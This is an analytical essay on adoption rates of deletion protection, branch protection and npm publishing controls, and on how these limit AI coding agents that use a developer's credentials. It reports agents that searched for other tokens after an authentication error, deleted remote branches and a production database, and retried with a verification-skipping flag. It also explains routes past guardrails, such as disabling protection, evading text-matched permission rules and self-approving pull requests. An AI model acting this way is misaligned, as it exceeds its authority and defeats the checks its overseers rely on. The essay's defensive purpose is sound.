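# How often deletion protection, branch rules and publishing controls are switched on, and what that means for AI coding agents

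## What server-side guardrails are and why agents make them matter

A server-side guardrail is a limit that a service enforces on every request, whatever program or person sent it. Software developers depend on three kinds of service that have such limits. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rent out databases, storage and computing power. Code hosts such as GitHub keep the shared copy of a project's source code. Package registries such as npm, the main one for JavaScript, distribute libraries for use in other programs. All three have settings that reject certain dangerous requests, such as deleting a database or overwriting a project's history. Some of these settings predate AI agents and were designed to prevent human mistakes. GitHub's *Protected branches and required status checks*, which announced one of them, opens with how easy it is to overwrite a colleague's work by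 pushing to the wrong branch.

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, is an AI system that runs commands and calls services to carry out software work. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) divides such a system into a language model, a set of tools, and a harness, the ordinary program that runs the loop between them. The model reads the transcript so far and emits a tool proposal, which consists of a tool's name and concrete arguments. The harness executes the proposal, so the model itself never touches a file or a network connection. The harness then adds the output to the transcript, and the model reads it again. Of these tools, the shell matters most when considering guardrails, because an agent with a shell can do nearly everything the developer using it can do from a terminal.

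### How an agent comes to hold a developer's authority

An agent on a developer's laptop usually has no account of its own at AWS, GitHub or npm. It runs as the developer's user and works with inherited credentials, which are the developer's keys, tokens and login sessions that it can use because it runs in the developer's environment. *SUDP* (2026), a proposed protocol for letting agents use secrets without holding them, calls material "authority-bearing" at a service if possessing it, or something derived from it that the service accepts, lets the holder perform operations there under the authority of the party that enrolled it. Inherited credentials fit this definition, which depends only on possession and so applies whether the holder is the developer, a script or a language model.

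An agent that runs an `aws` command on a developer's machine gets the developer's access without reading a key. The AWS command-line client keeps long-term keys in a plaintext file in the user's home directory, and temporary credentials and login tokens in cache folders beside it. It groups credentials into profiles and, according to AWS's documentation, uses the default profile when a command doesn't name one.

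Git, the version-control program, behaves much the same way. According to Git's manual, some code hosts accept an access token in place of a password. Git can store the token so that the user doesn't have to retype it. By default, it uses a credential stored for one repository on a host for the other repositories on that host too. An agent working on a side project can therefore push to the company's main repository if the token covers both. For package registries, the token is a line in npm's configuration, which can be stored in a per-user file in the home directory.

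An agent's authority depends on which credentials the developer gives it. In *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol*, AWS warns that developers often give agents their own administrator credentials, shared development roles or even production roles. AWS gives no figure for "often", so this is an experienced vendor's impression and can't be turned into a rate. An agent may also look for credentials it wasn't given. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens.

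A service usually cannot tell that an agent sent a request, because a request made with the developer's key looks like the developer's own. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) describes this as having "no agent principal separate from the user", where a principal is an identity to which a system grants permissions. There is little research on the problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists two papers in its category for work on how a downstream service could know which human a request traces back to.

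AWS offers a partial exception. It hosts servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call outside tools, and these servers label every request that passes through them. A company can then write a policy that denies labelled deletion requests without blocking the developer's own. But if the same agent runs `aws s3 rm` in a shell, the request goes straight to AWS with the developer's credentials and no label, so the policy doesn't apply. AWS acknowledges this limit and suggests removing general-purpose execution tools from agents that need only the MCP servers. That is reasonable advice for a billing assistant, but most coding agents would be of little use without a shell.

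(Agents that run on cloud infrastructure are a different case. There the operator assigns a role in advance, and can make it as narrow as the work allows. The inherited credential is mainly a problem of local machines.)

### One request, from the shell to the service

Suppose a developer asks an agent to remove an old test database, and the agent settles on the wrong one, a production database with the name `orders`. The request travels like this:

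1. The model reads the developer's message along with its standing instructions and proposes a shell command: `aws rds delete-db-instance --db-instance-identifier orders --skip-final-snapshot --delete-automated-backups`. RDS is Amazon's managed database service, and the last two options decline a final copy and discard the automatic backups in that region.
2. The harness compares the proposal with its permission rules. It runs the command, blocks it, or shows the developer a dialog and waits.
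3. The shell starts the AWS client, which picks up the default profile, signs the request with the developer's credentials and sends it over the internet.
4. AWS verifies the signature and checks whether the identity behind it has permission to delete databases.
5. RDS checks the settings of the database itself. If deletion protection is on, it returns an error. If not, it starts deleting.

A prompt acts at step 1. The developer may have written "never delete anything in production" in the project's instruction file, which presumably makes some bad proposals rarer. But Anthropic states in Claude Code's documentation that instructions affect what the model tries to do, without changing what the program allows. They also don't prevent this particular mistake, because the agent believes that `orders` is a test database and so thinks it is following the instruction.

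The permission dialog acts at step 2. It is more reliable than a prompt because ordinary code enforces it, whatever the model has concluded. The first of its two weak points is that its rules match the text of a command. A rule that forbids commands beginning with `git push` has no effect on `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic says such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". An agent can also write a short Python script that calls AWS directly, so the words `delete-db-instance` never appear on a command line. It can do this without trying to evade the rule, since scripts are a normal way to get work done.

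The other weak point is the person who reads the permission prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. The high approval rate would be harmless if users rejected the dangerous commands, so Anthropic tested whether they do. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

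These numbers deserve some suspicion, because the testers worked in a purpose-built environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the dialog with its own automated classifier. People guarding their own production database may well check more carefully. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still let through well over half.

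The classifier did much better in the same study, blocking 89%. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. This is hard to fix from inside the conversation, because the evidence for consent is often a vague sentence such as "clean up the PR". Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

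Even better dialogs and classifiers would only cover one program on one machine. The `orders` database also takes requests from a colleague's laptop, an agent made by a rival company, the build server, and that short Python script. Even if a team configured Claude Code perfectly, Cursor could still delete the database.

All of these requests have to pass through steps 4 and 5, so a server-side rule binds every client, while the other two controls don't. According to AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018), the protection applies in the web console, the command-line client and the programming interface that both use. Limits on what a role may do work the same way. AWS notes that if the developer's role lacks permission to delete objects, the agent can't delete them through a shell or an MCP server.

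None of this gives the agent more power than the developer already had. But AWS argues that broad permissions were tolerable because a human used judgement before acting on them, and that an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds without that judgement. Given the 97%, human judgement may have been a weaker safeguard than people assumed. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote Git branches after misreading an instruction, and another that attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) against a production database. At the software company PocketOS, an agent with a broadly scoped token deleted the production database and the backups stored with it in a single call.

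Anthropic lists four reasons for such actions: overeagerness, honest mistakes, malicious instructions planted in something the agent reads, and a model with goals of its own, which the company says it doesn't currently see in practice. A classifier has to infer which actions the user would have wanted, whereas a rule at the service returns the same error in all four cases. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that, as a general design goal, an agent's authority should depend on explicit constraints rather than on what someone has persuaded the model to do.

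A server-side guardrail applies to every client, but some clients can remove it. A credential that can delete a database can often turn off its deletion protection first, with one call to `modify-db-instance`. An agent that treats an error as an obstacle might do that. In a similar case from Anthropic's log, a deploy command failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with a flag that skips verification. So when an agent inherits an administrator credential, deleting a protected database takes two wrong commands instead of one, and the second is much harder to issue by accident. The guardrail protects well against honest mistakes, less well against overeagerness, and very little against an attacker who has hijacked the agent. For stronger protection, an organization has to make sure the credential the agent inherits can't change the setting.

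### Three families of guardrail

Deletion protection is a setting that makes the service refuse to delete a resource until someone turns the setting off. On RDS, it blocks the `aws rds delete-db-instance` command above. It doesn't protect the data inside the database, so it won't stop an agent from connecting and emptying a table. The default can depend on how the database is created. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* lists it as on for databases created in the web console, while AWS's *deletionProtection*, a reference entry for the programming interface, lists it as off. Agents mostly create databases through the programming interface.

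Branch protection consists of rules on a code host that restrict who may push to, rewrite, delete or merge into a branch, which is a named line of development. For example, the command `git push --force origin main` replaces the shared history of the main branch with the sender's version and can drop other people's commits. GitHub rejects that push if a rule covers the branch. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, by default each rule blocks force pushes and branch deletion but exempts repository administrators. An agent with an administrator's token is also exempt.

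Publishing controls govern who may upload a new version of a package, and how. On npm, the command `npm publish` uploads the new version, and anyone who installs the package can then receive it. npm's *Requiring 2FA for package publishing and settings modification* describes three levels of control for each package. The strictest requires a second proof of identity, beyond the login, when publishing and rejects stored publish tokens, so an agent that has only the developer's token cannot publish. The middle level accepts some tokens. GitHub, which owns npm, plans to stop tokens that skip the second proof from publishing directly, and GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) gives January 2027 as the target.

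Most server-side guardrails are optional and stop nothing when they are off. In *6 security settings every GitHub maintainer should enable this week*, GitHub's security researchers are still urging people to turn on branch protection. How often a server would refuse an agent's wrong command therefore depends first on the share of databases, branches and packages where someone has turned the guardrails on.

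## What an adoption rate counts

A team can have branch protection turned on and still have its main branch overwritten by a force push. "Turned on" can mean several things, and reports often don't distinguish them. GitHub offers branch protection for free on public repositories but requires a paid plan for private ones, so some teams can't turn it on. Where it is available, an administrator turns it on by writing a rule that covers the branch. The rule applies to administrators only if someone also selects a further setting. Even a rule that applies to everyone may not block force pushes, because GitHub lets a team permit them while keeping the branch's other protections. A rule will stop an agent's force push only if it blocks force pushes and applies to the credential the agent uses.

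Rulesets, GitHub's newer form of branch protection, can also be in place without blocking anything. GitHub's *About rulesets* lists three statuses: active, evaluate and disabled. In evaluate mode, GitHub records which pushes would have broken the rule but lets them all through. A company with a ruleset in evaluate mode on every repository could truthfully report that it has rulesets everywhere, even though an agent could still overwrite any branch. An active ruleset can also exempt people, teams or apps through a bypass list.

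Orca Security's *2026 State of AppSec Report* (2026) shows how easily these states get mixed up. The company, which sells cloud security software, found that 25% of organizations don't have branch protection enabled, 11% allow force pushes to the default branch, and 4% don't protect branches against deletion. These figures can't all describe what the server would do. A branch with no protection accepts a force push from anyone who can write to it, so at least 25% of organizations should allow force pushes. The 11% probably counts only organizations with existing rules that permit them. Reading it as the share of organizations exposed to a force push would understate that share by more than half.

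### One set of repositories, five rates

The formula itself is simple:

adoption rate = units with the guardrail on ÷ eligible units

The hard part is choosing what unit to count and deciding which units are eligible. In an invented example, 10 organizations have 1,000 repositories between them. One is a startup with 10 repositories, all with branch protection. The other nine have 110 repositories each. Eight of those protect only their five busiest repositories, and the last protects none, so 50 repositories are protected in total. In one month, developers across the 10 organizations make 10,000 commits (saved changes to the code), including 7,000 to the protected repositories.

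| Unit | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 50 ÷ 1,000 | 5% |
| Organizations with every repository protected | 1 ÷ 10 | 10% |
| Average of the organizations' own rates | (100% + 8 × 4.5% + 0%) ÷ 10 | 14% |
| Commits | 7,000 ÷ 10,000 | 70% |
| Organizations with at least one protected repository | 9 ÷ 10 | 90% |

All five rates are correct. Nine of the organizations also have at least one unprotected repository, so a writer could accurately report either that 90% of organizations use branch protection or that 90% leave some code unprotected.

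The rate per commit is probably the best guide to what a coding agent will encounter, since an agent mostly works where its developer works. It is a worse guide for an agent that tidies up old projects, which would work mostly in the 950 repositories without protection. But the rate per repository seems much less representative, because it gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as the company's main product.

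The rates also depend on which repositories count as eligible. Suppose the organization with no protection has only private repositories on a free plan. GitHub doesn't offer it branch protection, so there is a case for leaving it out. The rate per repository then rises to 50 ÷ 890, or 5.6%, and the share of organizations with at least one protected repository rises to 100%. Leaving it out is fair when measuring whether teams use what GitHub offers them, but a measure of what an agent could destroy should include its 110 repositories, because they still accept force pushes. The rates also depend on what state a rule must be in to count. If 30 of the 50 protected repositories exempt administrators, an agent with administrator credentials faces a binding rule in only 20 of the 1,000, or 2%.

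Gaps this wide occur in real data. Wiz, another cloud security company, reports in *State of SDLC Security 2026* (2026) that about 2% of repositories are public, yet roughly 54% of organizations have at least one. A year earlier, Wiz's *2025 State of Code Security* (2025) put the public share of repositories at 35%. The 35% covers GitHub alone, while the 2% covers every code host in the sample, so the difference does not by itself show that companies made their code private. The 2025 findings also switch from shares of repositories to shares of organizations and then of enterprises within a few paragraphs.

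Orca Security's 25% is similarly ambiguous. The company defines its percentages as the share of organizations "exhibiting each finding", but doesn't specify whether one unprotected repository is enough to count. In the invented example, the share of organizations "without branch protection" is 10% if every repository must be unprotected and 90% if one is enough.

That denominator may have a second problem. Orca Security also reports that 31% of organizations don't require signed commits, which carry cryptographic proof of who made them. That would mean 69% do require them, which seems implausibly high for such a demanding rule. Perhaps many organizations in the sample never connected their code host to the product, so it could not report any findings about their repositories. If the 31% is roughly the share that did connect, the 25% without branch protection would be about four in five of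 the organizations whose settings were visible. This is a guess, but it shows how much the rate depends on which organizations are counted.

### Who is in the sample

A scan of public settings reads what a code host shows to outsiders. Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues (2022), in *OpenSSF Scorecard*, used the tool of that name, which automatically scores repositories from 0 to 10 on security practices. They started with about 1.49 million npm package names, linked 948,000 of them to GitHub repositories, and obtained scores for 832,000, or 56% of the original list. They checked 50 of the packages without scores and couldn't access their repositories. Scorecard worked only with GitHub at the time, so packages with code on other hosts are also missing. About 10% of the packages with scores had at least the lowest tier of branch protection.

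That 10% is probably too low for repositories in active use. In the same scan, 86% of npm packages and 76% of those on PyPI, the main registry for Python, failed the check for recent maintenance. A package that one person wrote and abandoned has little need for branch protection, and agents presumably don't do much work there. The scan also counts packages rather than repositories, so a repository shared by several packages is counted several times.

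A scan can also overstate adoption. Scorecard needs an administrator's token to check whether an older-style branch protection rule applies to administrators. Without the token, it scores the repository as if the rule did. An outside scan therefore makes repositories look safer than they are for an agent with administrator credentials. Rulesets are easier to check, since anyone who can read a repository can see its active ones. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for rules* describes a query that returns only active rules, so a scan that uses it won't count rules that are only being tested in evaluate mode.

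A scan also needs a category for inconclusive results. Zahan and colleagues recorded branch protection as off for 88% of packages and inconclusive for just under 2%, but in their discussion they combine the two and report that 90% had it disabled. That makes little difference here, but on their check for automated packaging workflows, 99% of npm packages were inconclusive. Counting those packages as having no such workflow would be an unsupported claim about almost the whole registry.

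The largest gap in public scans is private code. If Wiz's 2% is typical of large companies, a public scan misses about 98% of those companies' repositories. It is hard to guess which way this biases the result for companies. Companies are more likely to have paid plans and several people working on the same branch, both of which favor protection. But outsiders can't see a private repository, so there is less pressure to make it look well kept.

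Security vendors can see private repositories because their customers give them access. Orca Security drew its 2026 data from 1,079 production organizations in the United States and Europe. Wiz used more than 1,000 enterprise environments, and acknowledges that they may skew toward large companies built around cloud services. Such samples leave out freelancers, hobbyists and most small firms, along with companies that use a rival's product or none. Vendors also see only the systems their customers connect, so Wiz describes its percentages as lower bounds on how often a technology or configuration appears. When the configuration is a security gap, a lower bound on the share of organizations that have it is an upper bound on the share that don't.

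Package registries have the most complete records. A registry receives every upload, so it can count them all and log whether each one came with a stored token or a short-lived credential. Its records leave out the packages that companies keep on private registries. Most of the error comes from the choice of denominator. Zahan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that in 2021 more than 58% of npm packages had gone over two years without maintenance. A rate per package therefore understates adoption among projects that still make releases. A rate per upload can overstate adoption, because a project that publishes automatically every night counts hundreds of times a year and is probably more likely than most to have modern publishing controls. The share of accounts with two-factor authentication (2FA) also overstates how often the registry would stop an agent that holds a token, because some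 stored tokens publish without 2FA.

Questionnaires cover companies that scanners can't inspect, but they measure what people believe. DigiCert's *The State of Software Supply Chain Security 2026* (2026) reports answers from 222 IT and security professionals, of whom 67% work at companies with at least 1,000 employees and 35% are directors or above. Even if these people were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way. Nearly half rated their organization's program as advanced, although DigiCert found inconsistent automation and uneven readiness for compliance among the same organizations. A director may know that the company has a policy requiring branch protection without knowing how many repositories follow it. People who run a security program also have a reason to think well of it. Questionnaires therefore probably overstate adoption, and they are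 worse than any of the other methods at distinguishing a written policy from an enforced one.

### Whether vendor samples overstate adoption

People often discount vendor data because they assume that companies that buy security products care more about security than companies that don't. Others suspect that vendors exaggerate the problem to sell their products. Both can be true, because a vendor's customer base affects which companies are in the sample, and its sales motive affects which results it publishes and how it words them.

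Customer selection surely matters in a comparison with everyone who writes software, including students and hobbyists. It may not matter much among large companies, since most of them buy some kind of security product. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) includes customers of its monitoring and logging products, who need not have bought any security product. Legit Security's *2025 State of Application Risk* (2025) relies on initial assessments of enterprises, presumably done before the product could change much. But those enterprises chose to be assessed, perhaps because they were unusually careful or had just had a security scare.

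Vendors' sales motive shows in what they choose to announce. Orca Security's announcement of its report listed six groups of findings, all about shortcomings, and ended with a description of its own platform. The numbers may still be accurate, because a vendor can get an alarming figure from accurate data by reporting the share of organizations with at least one problem.

Legit Security reported that 100% of organizations had high or critical risks in their development environments. The enterprises in its sample had from hundreds to tens of thousands of repositories, so it would be very surprising if any had no such risks. Suppose each repository has a 1% chance of a serious fault, independently of the others. An organization with 10 repositories then has about a 10% chance of at least one fault (1 − 0.99^10), and an organization with 500 has a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.99^500). Real faults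 cluster, because one careless team can misconfigure everything it owns, so the true probability would be lower. Even so, this measure can count a large company as having serious risks when 99% of its repositories are fine.

An adoption rate is higher when the vendor counts every organization that has a guardrail anywhere. Datadog counts an organization as using an AWS data perimeter, a restriction on where requests may come from, if any statement in any of its policies qualifies. A large company with many teams will often meet this criterion by accident.

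Figures of the form "X% of organizations use this guardrail" probably do overstate adoption, as is commonly claimed, because customer selection and the at-least-one rule both push them up. For figures of the form "X% of organizations have a gap", the at-least-one rule pushes the figure up and customer selection pushes it down. In a sample of very large companies, the at-least-one rule probably has the larger effect. Measuring either effect would require comparing a vendor's customers with a random sample of companies, and none of these vendors provides that comparison.

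### A checklist for reading a figure

1. Unit: Does the percentage count repositories, organizations, packages, accounts, uploads or commits? If it counts organizations, is one protected resource enough to qualify, or one unprotected resource enough to fail?
2. Population: Who could have been in the sample, and who is missing? Does the denominator include abandoned projects, resources for which the service doesn't offer the guardrail, or settings that the tool couldn't read?
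3. Date: When did the researchers collect the data, as opposed to publishing it? Zahan and colleagues' scores date from May 2022, and the share of organizations with a data perimeter in Datadog's sample rose from 40% to 55% in a single year.
4. State: Does the figure measure whether the service offers the guardrail, whether someone has switched it on, whether it binds administrators, or whether it would reject the particular command an agent might send?

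## Branch protection and required review in source repositories

Most developers on a team can write to its repositories, and so can an agent that works with their credentials. Without branch rules, write access is enough to add commits to the main branch, overwrite its history, delete other branches and merge unreviewed work. Code hosts offer a separate rule to block each of these actions.

### What each rule refuses

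The rule against force pushes blocks `git push --force origin main`. An agent can end up trying this command without meaning to rewrite anyone's history. For example, it might tidy up by combining two commits that are already on the server. Git then rejects a normal push because the local history no longer extends the server's. Adding `--force` gets past the error, but it also removes from the branch any commits colleagues have pushed in the meantime. Those commits often survive in a colleague's copy, so Scorecard's documentation slightly overstates the damage when it describes this as overwriting code irrevocably.

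The rule against deletion blocks commands such as `git push origin --delete release-2.1`. GitHub already prevents deletion of a repository's default branch (usually `main`), so this rule matters mostly for release branches and branches that hold unfinished work. A rule covers only the branches whose names match its pattern, so the agent in Anthropic's incident log that deleted remote branches could have done so even if `main` had been well protected.

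A pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another. When the main branch requires one, GitHub rejects an ordinary `git push origin main`. This is probably the rule an agent runs into most often, since adding commits is its normal work. The rule alone doesn't involve a second person, because the agent can push to a new branch, open a pull request and merge it seconds later using `gh pr merge` in GitHub's command-line client.

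Required review makes the agent wait for somebody else. GitHub doesn't let the author of a pull request approve it, and an agent with the developer's token is the author as far as GitHub can tell. There are still ways past the rule:

- An approval can stay valid after the branch changes. An agent could get approval for a small fix, push something else to the same branch and merge both. Further settings prevent this by dismissing old approvals or by requiring approval of the latest push.
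- Some organizations let GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, approve pull requests. An agent that can edit the automation could then arrange its own approval. Orca Security's *State of AppSec Report* (2026) lists this setting in 13% of organizations.
- An agent can approve a colleague's pull request in its developer's name. Scorecard doesn't count reviews by bots as code review, but it has no way to recognize a bot that uses a person's account.

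### How Scorecard scores a branch

Most of the public data on branch protection comes from Scorecard. Its check covers the default branch and any branch the project has used for a release. It awards points in five tiers, and a repository must meet every requirement in one tier before earning points in the next.

| Tier | Total points | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | No force pushes; no branch deletion |
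| 2 | 6 | At least one reviewer; pull requests for all changes\*; branch up to date before merging\*; approval of the latest push\* |
| 3 | 8 | At least one automated check must pass before merging |
| 4 | 9 | At least two reviewers; review by the code's designated owners |
| 5 | 10 | Old approvals lapse after new commits\*; rules apply to administrators\* |

When Scorecard runs without an administrator's token, it counts the requirements marked with an asterisk as met. Tier 2 then depends mostly on whether the branch requires a reviewer, and a repository that passes tier 4 automatically gets the last point.

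Those gaps apply to older-style branch protection rules. Scorecard's documentation has also covered rulesets since at least May 2024, and Scorecard can read all of these settings in a ruleset without special access. For rulesets, though, the error about administrators is the opposite, because Scorecard records the rules as not applying to administrators if the ruleset exempts anyone, even a single release bot.

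Scorecard's points are a poor measure of protection against an agent. Whether the rules apply to administrators affects only the tenth point, but it can determine whether the other rules stop an agent that has an administrator's token. A lone maintainer who blocks force pushes for everyone, including herself, scores 3 out of 10. The shares of repositories that reach tier 1, where the server rejects force pushes, and tier 2, where it also rejects unreviewed merges, are more useful. A score of zero most likely means that the repository has no rule on the branches Scorecard examined, because GitHub's rules block force pushes and deletion by default.

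### What scans of public repositories found

The measured share of public repositories with some branch protection ranges from about 10% to 30% across studies, and much of that variation probably comes from which repositories the researchers chose.

The 10% figure comes from a May 2022 scan by Zahan and colleagues, which covered npm packages and 191,483 PyPI packages. The rates for the two registries were nearly identical, at 10.2% and 10.3%. The average score over all packages with a conclusive result was 0.5, so the protected ones must have averaged about 5. That is more than the 3 points for tier 1, so a fair number of them did more than block force pushes and deletion. These figures are more than four years old and predate rulesets.

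The Eclipse Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, audited its own repositories in the same year. Barbero (2022) published the results on August 31 in *State of the Eclipse Foundation GitHub repositories*. The audit covered 1,026 repositories from 254 projects, and more than 80% had no branch protection. Even the foundation scanned without administrator access, because GitHub limits how many requests a scanner can make.

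Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, studied npm again with a more selective sample. From 2.12 million packages, they kept those with code on GitHub, at least one dependency, and at least one other package that relied on them. They then excluded repositories that held more than one package, which left 172,999, and obtained Scorecard scores for 146,951 of these. The branch protection score was zero for 85.9% and above zero for 14%. They cite Scorecard's public dataset as of March 2024 and ran the tool themselves on repositories missing from it, so the scores probably date from around then or somewhat later.

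The two npm figures, 10% and then 14% two years later, cover different populations, so the difference is not a reliable measure of growth, though there may have been some. Counting only packages that other packages depend on excludes many abandoned experiments, which should raise the rate. Excluding repositories with several packages probably lowers it, because large, professionally run JavaScript projects are often organized that way. Scorecard also changed between the two scans.

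The highest public rate of branch protection comes from *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (Hegewald and Beyer, 2025), which scored 3,248 repositories in April 2025. The repositories came from a Dutch directory of research software and from the *Journal of Open Source Software*. The journal reviews the code of each submission and expects at least three months' work behind it, so the sample leaves out most throwaway projects. Even so, 69.6% of the repositories scored zero for branch protection. About 27% blocked both force pushes and deletion, 15.1% required at least one reviewer, and 0.1%, or about three repositories, got full marks.

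These are the most useful public figures for assessing what an agent could do, because they separate the rules. An agent with ordinary write access could overwrite or delete an important branch in roughly 73% of these repositories, and could merge unreviewed work in roughly 85%. In the roughly 12% that account for the difference, the server would refuse a force push but accept any new commit, however bad. About 3% scored above zero without fully meeting tier 1, so a repository with some protection may still allow force pushes.

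The evidence on stricter settings is weaker. Hegewald and Beyer describe the 15.1% as also requiring pull requests, up-to-date branches and approval of the latest push. Where a repository uses an older-style rule, Scorecard would have assumed that all three were required. The 0.1% figure doesn't show how many repositories apply their rules to administrators, because a project can miss full marks by requiring one reviewer instead of two. None of these studies measures the share of repositories whose rules would stop an agent with an administrator's token.

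### Review by habit and review by rule

Many teams review code without a rule requiring it. In the Eclipse Foundation's audit, about 25% of repositories had few or no code reviews, and the rest had them often or systematically. Since fewer than 20% had branch protection, at least 55% must have reviewed code regularly without it. The gap is smaller in Zahan and Williams's npm repositories, where 24% scored above zero for code review and 14% for branch protection.

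Habits work fairly well among colleagues who know them. An agent may not know them, and even one instructed to wait for review can misjudge whether a change needs it. The server would accept the push even if the change did need review. Switching the rule on would cause these teams little inconvenience, as Barbero also thought, because they already work as if it were on.

Eclipse projects often lacked branch protection partly because each repository had to be configured separately. Barbero wrote in *Update on Security improvements at the Eclipse Foundation* (November 2022) that setting up protection by hand on more than 1,000 repositories didn't scale. The foundation found no existing tool that met its requirements, so it started to write one that would define a default configuration and record only each project's exceptions. Almost three months after the audit, the tool was still mainly collecting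 existing settings. Eclipse knew about the problem, wanted to fix it and had outside funding, but still needed months. A low rate of protection therefore doesn't necessarily mean that maintainers considered the rules and rejected them.

Protection may also slow people down. Zahan and Williams compared repositories of similar age, size and popularity, and found that those with stronger branch protection had fewer known vulnerabilities but took longer to update their dependencies. Waiting for required approvals could explain the slower updates, though other differences between the projects could account for both results. The study didn't count overwritten branches or lost commits, so it doesn't show how much of that damage the rules prevent.

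### Whether dormant projects explain the low rates

All these figures may mostly describe inactive repositories, where agents seldom work. In Zahan and Williams's sample, 86.7% of repositories scored zero on maintenance, which roughly means no recent activity. Archived repositories with no branch rules also count as unprotected, even though GitHub makes them read-only and nobody can push to them.

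For npm, the objection could be entirely right. Only 13.3% of the repositories in that sample were active and 14% had protection, so every active repository could have been protected. Zahan and Williams report the two rates separately, so their figures don't show how many active repositories were protected.

In other samples, dormant repositories can explain only part of the low protection rate. About half of the Eclipse repositories had more than a few commits in the previous 90 days, and fewer than 20% of all the repositories had protection. Even if every protected repository was active, at most about 40% of the active ones had protection. The same calculation gives an upper limit on the rate among active repositories in each sample. The overall rate is a lower limit if active projects are at least as well protected as dormant ones.

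| Sample | Some protection | Active | Possible rate among active ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm packages, 2022 | 10.2% | 13.9% | 10% to 73% |
| PyPI packages, 2022 | 10.3% | 24.1% | 10% to 43% |
| Eclipse repositories, 2022 | under 20% | about 50% | up to 40% |
| npm repositories, published 2025 | 14% | 13.3% | 14% to 100% |
| Research software, April 2025 | 30.4% | 36.5% | 30% to 83% |

PyPI fits the objection least well. Its packages were active nearly twice as often as npm's, yet the two registries had the same rate of branch protection. If dormancy were the main cause of low protection, PyPI's rate should have been much higher. The two communities differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Together with the Eclipse figures, though, it makes me doubt that most active public projects had branch protection in 2022. The 2025 figures allow a much wider range, and the share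 of active research software with branch protection could be above or below half.

Scorecard's maintenance check is a flawed measure of whether a repository is "active", since it fails all repositories less than 90 days old because they are too new to judge. A new project where an agent writes most of the code every day would count as unmaintained.

### One-person projects

Many projects can't require review because they have a single maintainer and no second person to approve changes, as Scorecard's documentation acknowledges. Zahan and Williams also found that repositories with more contributors scored higher on code review, with a correlation of 0.61, the strongest between any two of the predictors they examined. But small teams don't account for all the missing review. In an earlier manual inspection, Zahan and colleagues found nine heavily used packages with more than one contributor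 and no sign of code review.

The objection doesn't apply to blocking force pushes and deletion, which requires no second person. Blocking them hardly inconveniences a lone maintainer, except on the rare occasions when history has to be rewritten, for example to remove illegal material. The usual reason for leaving the rule off is that nobody else's work could be overwritten. Once an agent pushes to the same repository, there are effectively two contributors, and one can overwrite the other's work.

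Lone maintainers are administrators of their own repositories, so by default an older-style branch rule exempts them and any agent with their token. A new ruleset applies to everyone except those added to its bypass list. The scans can't detect this difference, so two one-person projects with the same Scorecard result may differ in whether they block an agent's force push. As with deletion protection, an agent whose token can change the settings could also switch the ruleset off before pushing.

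### Errors that researchers found by hand

Zahan and colleagues took the 25 packages with the most dependents from each registry, 50 in all, and compared Scorecard's results with what GitHub's own interface showed. Scorecard reached no conclusion about branch protection for 13 of the 50. Sometimes it had looked for a branch that didn't exist or missed one that did, and sometimes the main branch had an unusual name. In other cases protection was off, and Scorecard should have given a zero.

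The 26% failure rate comes from 50 packages that weren't a random sample. Across all packages, the inconclusive share was below 2%. Scorecard seems to have failed much more often on the most widely used packages, perhaps because they have more release branches and more complicated histories. Even if every inconclusive npm package was in fact protected, the overall share with protection would rise only from 10.2% to 11.9%. The failures would matter far more in an estimate for just the few hundred most important packages.

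This fault seems to have largely disappeared since. In Zahan and Williams's sample, Scorecard was inconclusive about branch protection in only 7 of 146,951 repositories. Some failures may now show up as wrong scores instead, and Scorecard's project page warns that its checks produce false positives and false negatives. The best test would be to compare outside scans with the results owners get using an administrator's token, but none of these studies does that for more than a handful of repositories.

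Newer raw data is public. Scorecard's maintainers scan the million most critical GitHub projects every week, judging importance by direct dependencies, and publish the scores in an open database. A researcher could take the current scores, keep only the maintained projects, and count how many block force pushes. This would replace the wide ranges in the table above with a single figure for each group and show whether rates have risen since agents became common.

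### Private repositories and company code

GitHub offers branch protection and rulesets for private repositories only on its paid Pro, Team and Enterprise plans. Private projects on the Free plan tend to have one developer and no formal process, so they may well be among the places where agents are least restricted. None of the sources here counts these projects.

Most companies have paid plans, but there is little evidence about their settings. That evidence comes from security vendors, and only one of the three vendor reports considered here gives a rate per repository.

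Orca Security's report uses data from the third quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. It found that 25% of organizations have no branch protection, 24% allow unrestricted pushes to the default branch, 26% don't require automated checks before merging, and 26% don't require code review. These may largely be the same weakness, because a single missing rule leaves a branch without required review, required checks or limits on pushes.

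All these percentages count organizations and can't be reliably converted into a share of repositories. The review findings also add to the suspicion that only about 31% of the organizations had connected a code host, because none exceeds 31%, even the one for requiring fewer than two reviewers. Taken at face value, that finding would mean at least 69% of organizations require two or more reviewers, yet only about three of the research repositories had full marks. If the suspicion is right, the 26% of organizations with no required review would be about 84% of those whose settings Orca Security could see.

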